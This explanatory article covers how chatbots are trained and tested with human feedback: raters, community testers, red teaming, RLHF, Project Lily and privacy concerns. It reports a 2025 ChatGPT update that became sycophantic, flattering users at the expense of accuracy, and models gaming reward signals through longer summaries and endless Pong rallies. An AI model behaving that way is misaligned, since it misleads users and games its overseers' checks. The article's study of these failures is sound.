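# Human feedback and community testing for conversational AI

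## What raters and community testers do in the making of a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. The model gets most of its abilities, including its grammar and knowledge of facts, from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text on pages from the internet. Because predicting a web page is a different task from following instructions, a model that has only been pre-trained will often continue a request instead of fulfilling it. Developers correct this largely through human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the developer uses their judgements to change the model. Other people test new versions before public release, and their reports help the developer decide whether and how to launch.

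A *rater* is a person, usually paid, who judges chatbot answers under written instructions, called *guidelines*. Research papers also call raters labelers, annotators, crowdworkers or contractors. The rater typically sees a prompt with one or more answers and gives a judgement in a fixed form, often a pairwise comparison, which means choosing the better of two answers. For InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI's workforce has since grown to hundreds of contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies.

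A *community tester* is a selected or volunteer user who tries an unreleased or limited version of a chatbot and reports on it, rather than marking pairs of answers. According to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*, Google recruits "power users" to try unreleased features of its Gemini app and asks applicants about their profession and their experience with rival assistants. Business customers can also be testers. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how a small group of firms got early access to Claude Opus 4.6 in the days before its launch. The legal-software company Harvey had experienced lawyers try the model on legal tasks. The team at bolt.new, a service for building web applications, avoided sharing first impressions so as not to bias one another, and by the end of the first day had filled a shared document with test applications and specific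 observations. Such reports can describe faults that a choice between two answers would not reveal, but they are much harder to count. Anthropic writes that early testers shape the version it ships, but it names no specific change that came out of these tests, and the post also serves to promote the model.

*Red teaming* is a deliberate search by testers for harmful or rule-breaking behaviour. It is defined by its aim, so staff, outside specialists, raters and community testers can all do it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers at Anthropic one of two tasks in nearly identical chat windows. Those on the helpfulness task asked for help with any text-based job and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. Those on the red-teaming task tried to provoke bad behaviour,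 such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more *harmful* answer, so the conversation grew worse step by step. A model trained mainly to predict judgements of one quality did much worse than chance at predicting judgements of the other. Training on a mixture of both largely fixed this, but a stored judgement is still of little use to a developer who doesn't know which question the rater was answering.

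### One candidate model, from first draft to general release

Developers usually start turning a newly pre-trained model into a chatbot with supervised fine-tuning, in which they show the model prompts with good answers and adjust it to make similar answers more likely. Raters wrote such answers for InstructGPT, whose fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had its trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them.

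Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that training a model to imitate human-written examples does not penalize important errors, such as inventing a fact, more than unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. The model also learns to copy the weak examples along with the good ones.

The candidate model now drafts its own answers, and raters judge them. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two answers at every turn and continued the conversation from the one they chose. The stored prompts, answers and human judgements of which answers are better are called *preference data*. Anthropic's first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness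 and 42,000 from red teaming, about four per conversation.

The next stage needs far more judgements than people can supply. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by repeatedly trying things and receiving a score, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes human ratings as "costly, slow, and inconsistent". The developer therefore uses the preference data to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how highly people would judge an answer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. During training, the developer adjusts it until the answer that raters preferred tends to get the higher number.

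Once the reward model is ready, the candidate writes answers to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The whole procedure, from the human comparisons to the adjusted chatbot, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Scoring answers with the reward model saves a lot of human labour. In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without any new human judgement. They acknowledge that the resulting model follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than any broader "human values".

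A reward model is most reliable on answers that resemble those people have compared. As the chatbot improves, its answers move away from that range, and the developer has to collect new comparisons from raters. Bai and colleagues did this roughly weekly for about five weeks, giving crowdworkers the latest models each time, and the crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. The researchers acknowledge that the crowdworkers probably improved over the same period, so the raw comparison may overstate the method's benefit. They ran another experiment with the amount of data held constant to rule out some other explanations.

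The developer then tests the candidate as a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company did this for updates to ChatGPT. OpenAI ran the candidate on fixed sets of test questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and on safety tests that could block a launch. Staff with long experience of the model's intended behaviour also spent significant time talking to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". For frontier models, both staff and outsiders also did red teaming.

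Outsiders can take part in safety testing in several ways. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* mentions a standing network of red teamers, independent testing organisations and the American and British AI safety institutes, and invites safety researchers to apply for access. In September 2026 the company also promised that outside evaluators could examine a model during training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company did not say who these evaluators would be or what access they would get.

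In a *staged release*, the developer opens the model to larger and larger groups and can stop or turn back between steps. The first group may be a few customers or community testers. After its own checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of people, randomly giving each user one of two versions. It compares their thumbs up and down, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. Developers can also let the public try a model on a comparison site. Willison (2024) quotes an invitation from LMSYS, the research group behind the site Chatbot Arena, for developers to test unreleased models there under anonymised names.

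Companies sometimes release a model in stages for reasons other than finding faults. According to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in 2026 because the US government had asked it to, and planned a broad release within weeks. Outsiders can learn little from such a preview about how much testing it involved.

After general release, ordinary use produces the next round of feedback. This *in-product feedback* includes thumbs up or down, written reports and requests to regenerate an answer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview partly to collect such feedback, and ran a feedback contest that offered up to $500 in credits. Developers can also use these signals directly in training, with some risk. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs ratings when training an update of its GPT-4o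 model. The updated chatbot was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. Its early assessment was that the thumbs signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

### Origins in robots and summaries

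The method comes from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that a person can recognise but cannot demonstrate or write down as a scoring rule. Their best-known example is a simulated robot's backflip. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the robot trained to raise the model's score while the person kept judging new clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. On a set of standard robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training with the true score. Video games were harder, and in one of them, Qbert, 5,500 human comparisons were not enough to get the system past the first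 level. The team also tried gathering all comparisons at the start of training, with a computer standing in for the human judge. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to text, training models on 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to those by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. This was partly because the models had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points. General assistants followed in 2022. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times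 larger, and preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Anthropic's assistant appeared in April. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* notes that DeepMind introduced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback that could search the internet, shortly before ChatGPT. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how OpenAI collected the data.

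### Judging answers without an answer key

Much of what people ask a chatbot for has no single right answer, and a program cannot easily tell whether a story is good or whether advice fits the person who asked for it. When OpenAI's contractors sorted the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and another 11.2% for ideas. Classification, extracting information from a text and answering questions from a given text, where a program might compare the result with an answer key, together made up 8%. Those figures describe customers of an early developer tool, not today's chatbot users.

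Automatic scores exist for some open-ended tasks, such as summarisation, but they fall short. The standard score for summaries, ROUGE, measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model predicted people's preferences better than ROUGE did. They also found that human judges preferred the summaries produced by training for the reward model's score to those produced by training for ROUGE. More generally, Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to have its largest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise.

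However, raters' preferences are not a reliable check on whether an answer is true. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work, even though their instructions included the words "lying isn't helpful". In 2022, OpenAI listed as one of ChatGPT's limitations that reinforcement learning had "currently no source of truth".

Machines have since taken over some of the work. A program can compare the answer to a sum with the known result, or run code against a set of tests, without a rater. In its 2025 account, OpenAI lists correctness among the things it considers when it sets rewards, along with helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For supervised fine-tuning, it uses answers written by existing models as well as by people. Models can also act as graders. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), subtitled *Harmlessness from AI Feedback*,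 moved judgements about harm from raters to a model, although it still credits a colleague with support for collecting human feedback. Outsiders can't easily tell how far this shift has gone, because OpenAI does not publish the weight it gives to each signal.

OpenAI's contractors were still rating replies in September 2026, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it too uses human review to improve its models. In *Position*, a paper at a major machine-learning conference that year, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe RLHF as the dominant way of aligning language models with human values. They argue that the field has worked hard on what to do with raters' responses but has seldom asked whether those responses express a preference at all. They accept that many raters do have a preference when one answer is clearly better. But on harm, political neutrality or emotional support, they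 argue, a rater may be making up a view on the spot because the form requires an answer.

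## Choosing the conversations and the people who rate them

Raters are probably more likely to make up a view on the spot when they can't tell what the user wanted, or when they know little about the subject. Developers can influence both, because they decide which conversations to show and which raters to hire.

### Where the prompts come from

For the first version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's raters wrote the prompts themselves. OpenAI's customers rarely gave the older GPT-3 models direct instructions, so the company had few real instructions to use. The raters wrote arbitrary tasks, aiming for variety, as well as instructions with several worked examples and tasks based on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

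When raters write their own prompts, they know what they meant, which makes the answers easier to judge, and the developer doesn't have to read anyone's private messages. But raters can only write prompts they think of, and they are unlikely to imagine a user who pastes in half an email thread without explanation, or one who is asking the same question for the third time because the first two answers failed.

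Anthropic's crowdworkers instead held live chats with a model, so they could ask follow-up questions and see how a mistake in one answer affected the next. But their needs were still mostly invented. Someone who asks for a cover letter as part of a paid task will probably never send it, so they won't find out whether it worked. Because each conversation continued from the answer the crowdworker had picked, the helpfulness chats also contain few examples of a model recovering from a poor answer.

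Real conversations show what people ask for. Once OpenAI had an early InstructGPT model, it sampled prompts from customers who tried the model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. It left out prompts from customers' finished products, removed near-duplicates, and took at most 200 prompts from any one customer so that heavy users would not dominate. More than 96% of the resulting prompts were in English.

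Raters can't ask users what they meant, so OpenAI asked its raters to infer the intention behind each prompt and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Skipping these prompts makes the judgements more reliable, but it removes many of the cases where a chatbot should ask a question before answering. Raters also can't see whether the user followed the advice or whether it worked. A sample of real conversations includes only people who use the chatbot and whose settings let the developer use their chats. For ChatGPT, this excludes business accounts unless they change the default.

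Companies also combine these sources. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) republishes journalist Varsha Bansal's investigation into the people who rate Google's AI products. One rater said the prompts on her screen were either from real users or synthetic, meaning machine-generated. Synthetic prompts are a cheap way to cover topics that few users raise, but they can differ from what people ask.

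### Generating the answers and picking the pairs

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the program running it picks one partly at random. Running the same model on the same prompt several times therefore gives different answers, and this is the simplest way to produce answers to compare.

However, answers from a single model often share the same faults, and raters can only choose among the answers they see. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had raters compare summaries from the model in training, its starting version, human writers and several simpler systems. For a later batch of its data, Anthropic used a reward model to score several drafts and showed crowdworkers the highest-scoring ones. Its reward models were less reliable at telling very good answers apart, probably because their training data contained few such answers.

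Developers can also collect more comparisons per prompt by showing raters more answers. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36, and the rater reads the prompt only once. Those 36 comparisons are less informative than 36 judgements about different prompts, because they all depend on one person's reading of one request.

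Raters' time is expensive, so a developer may want them to compare the pairs from which the reward model would learn most. Christiano and colleagues tried this in their work on robots and video games by training several reward models and having each predict which of two clips a person would prefer. They then showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

To see why they measured disagreement, suppose three reward models each estimate the chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B. If all three estimates are 0.5, the variance is zero. Every model predicts a close choice, and another judgement would probably change little. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is about 0.11. The existing data has led to conflicting predictions, and a person's choice would help show which of them are wrong.

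Christiano and colleagues selected pairs on which their reward models disagreed. They described this method as a crude approximation, and in some tasks it gave worse results than picking pairs at random. With chatbots, reward models may disagree because a prompt is garbled or because people differ about the answer, so the method can select many items on which raters are least reliable. The selected pairs are also untypical by design, so a developer that wants to know how often users get a good answer needs a separate random sample.

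### Hiring, screening and checking raters

OpenAI recruited InstructGPT's raters through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Because customers' prompts could touch on sensitive subjects, it wanted people who could recognise harmful text and were alert to the preferences of different groups. In a screening test, candidates flagged prompts and answers that were likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to real customer prompts. The researchers measured how closely these flags and rankings agreed with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it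 used these lists to assemble a team that together covered a broad range of topics and groups.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They treated these as soft limits and used their judgement to make the final choice. The test therefore favoured people who already shared the researchers' views about quality and offence, which is one reason the model's behaviour reflects those views.

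After screening, the raters agreed with each other on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random. If all pairs were equally hard and each rater independently picked the better answer with probability q, two raters would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and 72.6% agreement would mean that q is about 0.84. In practice, some pairs are easy, while on others the raters' choices are close to random.

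OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, to find out whether InstructGPT pleased only the people whose judgements had trained it. The second group preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the screened raters did. Its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened raters. The screening test therefore does not appear to have made raters more consistent with one another, though it may still have helped to find people who recognise sensitive content, which was its main purpose.

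Training after hiring may matter as much. Stiennon and colleagues report that raters in an earlier OpenAI project gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered poor. In their own study, they wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave raters regular feedback and kept measuring how often raters agreed with researchers, which was 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so a rater who disagreed with a researcher was not necessarily being careless.

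Guidelines can change during a project. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user while they were producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A developer that stores judgements from both periods has to record which guidelines each rater was following.

A developer can monitor raters by mixing *hidden check items* into their ordinary queue. These look like any other task, but the developer already knows which of the two answers is better. Suppose the developer includes 20 check items and requires at least 15 correct choices. Someone clicking at random would pass about 2% of the time, and a rater who normally gets 85% of such items right would pass about 93% of the time. A rater who normally gets 75% right would pass only about 62% of the time, so a single failed batch is weak grounds for dismissing anyone.

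Check items need a known right answer, so they mostly test whether raters are paying attention to easy cases. A rater who pastes every task into another chatbot may pass them easily. Developers can also audit raters' work by having an experienced rater review a sample of it, including any written reasons. Audits can cover harder cases, but they cost more and depend on the auditor's judgement. Developers can also have several people judge the same pair, but for InstructGPT, OpenAI used a single rater for most comparisons because of the cost.

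### Crowdworkers and specialists

Anthropic screened its early crowdworkers much more lightly. It spot-checked the conversations they wrote instead of testing their agreement with researchers, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues later measured agreement between crowdworkers and researchers at only about 63% and called it poor. The preference data was still good enough to train an assistant that people clearly preferred. The difference between this 63% and OpenAI's figures doesn't show how much screening helps, because the two companies used different tasks, and OpenAI's 72.6% measures agreement among raters rather than between raters and researchers.

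Companies now hire many raters for what they know. Google gets much of this work from GlobalLogic, which is owned by Hitachi. According to the workers in Casilli's repost, GlobalLogic divides them into "generalist raters" and better-paid "super raters", some of whom work in small groups with highly specialised knowledge. GlobalLogic had 25 super raters at the start, in 2023, and later almost 2,000. Many of the first recruits were teachers, and others included writers and people with doctorates in physics. Mercor, which supplies reviewers to OpenAI, likewise told Cox that it hires experts for their expertise and judgement (*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026).

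A specialist can notice errors that a general reader would miss, such as a wrong drug dose in an otherwise well-written answer, but this benefit is lost when the questions fall outside the specialist's field. One of Google's super raters said that he received several questions a day that he was not qualified to handle, and that he had recently had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics without knowing either subject. In December 2024, according to TechCrunch, Google stopped letting contractors skip prompts for lack of expertise, including prompts about healthcare. It told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of knowledge, which helps only if Google takes the note into account.

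### Project Lily, step by step

OpenAI's Project Lily combines real conversations with paid reviewers. Cox revealed the project on 14 September 2026, drawing on leaked internal documents, real prompts and an interview with someone who works with them. Clubic, a French technology site, gives the fullest account of a single task:

1. The reviewer picks a task on a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, from which OpenAI has tried to remove personal information. A summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user sometimes comes with it.
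2. The reviewer writes one sentence about what the user is trying to get.
3. The reviewer compares four answers from ChatGPT and notes at least three points that fit or break the guidelines.
4. The reviewer scores each answer from 1, meaning unacceptable, to 7, meaning hard to improve.
5. The reviewer justifies the scores in writing.

Like InstructGPT's raters, the reviewers have to judge answers to questions somebody else asked. The sentence about intent makes them settle on one reading of the request before they look for faults, and it lets a supervisor see later whether a strange score came from a misunderstanding. The noted points and the written justification serve a similar purpose. The scores on the seven-point scale also imply up to six comparisons between the four answers, or fewer if some tie.

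Reviewers check whether ChatGPT has answered the question, but much of what they look for is tone, including whether it flatters or patronises the user or uses too many emojis and stock AI phrases. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* explains that ChatGPT is allowed to say it found some information, but not to claim personal experience, for instance by presenting itself as a chef.

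Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, so an answer can score 7 even if it contains a false statement that isn't obvious to the reviewer. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team checks facts. Reviewers take extra care over medical, legal and financial answers that give no sources, but this alone doesn't establish whether a source supports the answer. Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's manual safety checks, which look for signs that a user might hurt someone. According to *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a report by the Russian news site The Insider, the documents don't identify the model that OpenAI is training this way.

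The documents support the account of what reviewers are supposed to do, but much of what is known about the experience of doing it comes from one contractor. The contractor told Cox that the work pays more than $50 an hour and is largely repetitive, and that its guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted one another. Crossing Hurdles, a recruitment firm, finds some of the reviewers, and Mercor pays them.

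### Raters who use AI to do the rating

Cox's second investigation, on 22 September, covered a wider set of OpenAI projects. According to one internal document, more than ten thousand contractors worked on such projects, compared with the hundreds he had reported for Project Lily. Another document banned contractors who review other contractors' work from using AI, including the writing assistant Grammarly and translation tools. They were also banned from using GPTZero or any other program that claims to detect AI-written text, on the grounds that these are unreliable. Reviewers were to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work and not to tell the contractor why they suspected AI use, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

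A made-up example shows why detectors are banned. Suppose one in ten written justifications comes from a chatbot, and a detector flags 90% of these but also 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 justifications, it would flag 90 correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of the flagged justifications would be honest. But human reviewers can make the same mistake. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, which an honest rater in a hurry might also show. A rater who is never told the grounds for suspicion will also find it hard to answer them.

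How often raters use AI is much less certain than what the rules are. Cox spoke to three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had lost their work for using AI. One contractor said that it happens all the time and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. One admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor confirmed that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and said that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so, but it gave no numbers. These accounts establish that removals happen, but not at what rate.

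Cox connected the practice with *model collapse*, a decline in quality that can follow when developers train models on text from other models. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* points out that his findings do not prove this happened at OpenAI. Machine judgements can also be useful, and Anthropic deliberately used them for questions of harm in *Constitutional AI*. The more immediate problem is that the developer mistakes a chatbot's judgements for a human's. A reward model trained on such data will partly learn the chatbot's preferences, and the developer won't know which judgements to discount.

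A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, described sabotaging the work by either ignoring the answers and choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst one. They doubted it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating, but told Cox that it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". This is one anonymous person's account of their own conduct, and Cox did not tie it specifically to OpenAI's projects.

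The contractor's doubt is reasonable if we look only at averages. If honest raters pick the better answer 80% of the time and one rater in twenty reverses every choice, the overall figure falls only to 77%. But few raters may work on a given language or specialist subject, and one saboteur among them can do much more damage. When only one person judges each pair, as was usual for InstructGPT, nobody can outvote a saboteur. Hidden check items should expose someone who always picks the worst answer quite quickly, but someone who sabotages only the close cases would be very hard to find.

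### Time limits and unclear instructions at Google's suppliers

For the investigation that Casilli republished, Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One rater started with 30 minutes for each task but within months had only 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes longer. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, two such answers take four minutes to read, which leaves eleven to check every claim and record a judgement. She said the shorter limit made her doubt the quality of her work. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, had ten minutes for each task.

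Instructions were also a problem. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in autumn 2024, had less than a week of training. Her managers first told her there was no time limit and that quality mattered more than quantity, then criticised her for being slow. After two months, she said, a supervisor told her to get the numbers done and not worry about what she was putting out. One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she had no expertise in. Another worker said that the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently, and that nobody told raters how Google would use their work.

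GlobalLogic had a second rater judge the same cases, and when the two disagreed, they met to reach a consensus. One worker said the more domineering rater would bully the other into changing their answer. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that such meetings can improve accuracy but that people with more motivation or cultural capital tend to sway the outcome. A developer that wants to measure agreement should record both judgements before the meeting, because high agreement afterwards may only show that one rater gave in.

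Wages at GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for super raters, according to the workers. A recruiter had approached Sawyer on LinkedIn about a job as a "writing analyst", but she ended up moderating violent and sexual material full time, without warning or, she said, mental health support. The company began rolling layoffs in 2025, and the number of raters fell to roughly 1,500.

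Ten people who agreed to talk to a journalist may be unhappier than their colleagues, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Raters elsewhere have made similar complaints, though. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a rater who worked for several outside companies also reports having too little time for careful work and never learning whose chatbot it was for. Google responded that raters' scores are one of many combined measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings would distort Google's assessment of its products rather than train the model directly. They could still affect the model later if Google's engineers use that assessment to decide what to change.

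### Privacy and consent for real chats

OpenAI runs each conversation through a program called Privacy Filter before Project Lily's reviewers see it. The reviewers also do not see usernames. OpenAI has released a version of the filter publicly and uses an adapted version internally. The filter is a small language model that labels text instead of writing it, marking details in eight categories: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Other software can then replace each marked detail with a placeholder.

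On a standard benchmark, the public version of the filter found about 98% of the personal details, and about 94% of what it marked was correct. If each detail had an independent 2% chance of being missed, a conversation with ten of them would have about an 18% chance of exposing at least one. The benchmark text is synthetic, so results on real chats may differ. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) warns that the filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials, and that it may do worse on text in languages other than English. The company also acknowledges errors in short texts, which provide little context, and states that the filter does not guarantee anonymity.

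The filter also leaves a lot of personal content in place by design. A diagnosis, an affair or a dispute with an employer fits none of the eight categories. According to the model card, the filter often keeps context that is not strongly linked to a person. Reviewers need some of this context, since they can't judge advice about an illness without knowing the illness. But several such details together may identify someone even if none would alone.

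ChatGPT's memory, which can carry information from one conversation to the next, adds to this risk. Project Lily's reviewers may see a "user memories summary" above the prompt. Cox reported that the summary can include personal context from earlier chats and sometimes a location. Reviewers can use it to judge whether an answer suits the person, but they also learn things the user did not mention in the conversation under review. In several of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential.

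A setting labelled "Improve the model for everyone" determines whether OpenAI may use a conversation in this way. It is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off by default for Enterprise, Business and Education accounts. Switching it off doesn't affect earlier conversations. Tom's Hardware points out that deleting a conversation may not prevent its use either, because a filtered copy may already be in a stored dataset.

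Cox's source doubted that users imagined a contractor was analysing their conversations. Cox asked OpenAI where it had told users about human review, but the company did not answer until after publication, when it pointed him to a help page stating that people may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old. OpenAI then changed a separate help page on opting out, but did not mention human reviewers there. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice, but on a page that few users are likely to have read.

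Anthropic and Google also have people review chats. Anthropic told Cox that it does so for users who have a setting called "Help improve our AI models" switched on, and that it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses. The Insider describes the setting as something users switch on, while Clubic writes that Anthropic reviews the chats of everyone who hasn't switched it off. Google states in Gemini's Privacy Hub that "humans may review some saved chats".

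In Europe, the main legal question is whether users received adequate notice. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, points to a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. The court held that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, before passing any of it on, and that this duty depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them. On this reading, OpenAI can't avoid the duty by arguing that a contractor would not recognise the user. The judgment does not settle whether a sentence on a help page fulfils the duty.

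Constantin also cites a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed on OpenAI in 2024, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the court ruled on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

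OpenAI set up an Irish company in 2024, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now its lead regulator in the EU. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) appeared in the same month as the Project Lily revelations but covers the regulator's work from 2021 to 2025. By early October 2026, no European regulator appears to have announced a case about Project Lily.

A recent Italian decision suggests how strictly a regulator might read such notices. In July 2026, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, faulted Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, partly because its privacy policy said only that user data "may be used to train and improve" its models. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* (2026) explains that this wording did not distinguish between building the original model and later refining it with users' conversations. Users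 could wrongly conclude that the company was already using their chats to refine the model. OpenAI's critics have nearly the opposite complaint, that people were reading chats without users realising it, but the Garante's demand for concrete information could apply to both cases.

Two days after Cox's first article, two American ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about the privacy of their conversations. Konnath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* that they allege people at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent.

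## Ways of asking for a judgement

A developer can ask a rater to pick the better of two answers to a prompt, score each one, check it against a list of requirements, or rewrite it. These tasks take different amounts of time, and the developer can't later recover information it didn't ask for.

### Choosing the better of two answers

For each pairwise comparison, the developer stores the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice. Most people find it easier to say which of two poems they prefer than to decide whether one poem deserves a 5 or a 6. But raters have to read and remember both answers and find the differences, which is hard when the answers are long.

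Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tested whether a different layout would help people compare answers. They recruited 160 people online and had each of them judge ten pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. A choice counted as correct if it matched the one made by Anthropic's crowdworkers, who often disagreed with the company's own researchers. With the usual side-by-side layout, participants were correct 61.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With a layout that also split the answers into short claims and linked similar ones, they were correct 66.3% of the time but took 18 seconds longer on average. One participant warned that people who study the separate claims may no longer read the answer as a whole.

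A bare choice between two answers doesn't record how much better the preferred one was, or whether either was any good. If both give wrong advice, the rater still has to pick one, and the record looks the same as if both were excellent.

### Turning choices into scores

Developers usually turn pairwise choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which *Introspective X Training* (2026) credits to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. The model gives each answer, or each chatbot, a score s. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

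P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(sA - sB)))

If the scores are equal, the chance of winning is one half. The developer calculates the difference in scores by taking the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. Suppose A wins 15 of 20 comparisons with B. The odds are 15 to 5, or 3 to 1, so the score difference is ln 3, about 1.10. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error is 1/√(20 × 0.75 × 0.25), about 0.52. A 95% range for the difference runs from about 0.09 to 2.11, which corresponds to A winning between 52% and 89% of the time. Twenty comparisons are enough to suggest that A is better, but not to estimate precisely how much better. Halving the standard error would take 80 comparisons.

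The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If B's score is 1.10 higher than C's, A's score is about 2.20 higher than C's, and A should beat C 90% of the time. This works only if people judge all three by roughly the same standard. If raters prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its warmth and C to A because it is shorter, no set of scores can fit their choices.

Only the differences between scores matter in this model, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. As a result, scores from reward models trained this way can be compared only between answers to the same prompt, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, their account of a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia. If a recipe scores 4 and a legal letter scores 2, the recipe is not necessarily the better answer.

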